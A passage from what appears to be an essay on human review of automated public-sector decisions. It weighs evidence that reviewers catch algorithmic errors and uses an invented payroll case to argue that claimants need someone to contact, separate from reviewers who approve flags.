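The evidence on human review is more mixed than Green suggests. Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught faulty scores, some bail judges outperformed the algorithm, and officials in Idaho raised most of the budgets they reconsidered. Most of these reviewers had useful information that the software lacked. Over-reliance also varies between groups, since the West Point cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Green's own demand that human review be tested makes sense only if some forms of it can pass.

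Improving accuracy is also only one of the jobs that Crootof and colleagues list for human reviewers. Ruth Keller, the cleaner in the invented payroll case, needs to explain to someone that the wages belong to another woman. If her city removed its reviewers because they missed most errors, the average accuracy of its decisions might not change, but she would have nobody to explain this to.

Crootof and colleagues warn that adding a person to explain an automated legal decision could win it trust even if the explanation is false. They cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. French administrative law offers some protection against this by requiring the person to understand and explain the basis of the algorithm's recommendation.

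Approving outputs and listening to claimants can be separate jobs. A city could stop paying staff to confirm fraud flags they have no time to check, and spend the money on an office that claimants can call before their payments stop. Keller would need someone there who could open her file, see the other woman's payroll record and cancel the flag that day.
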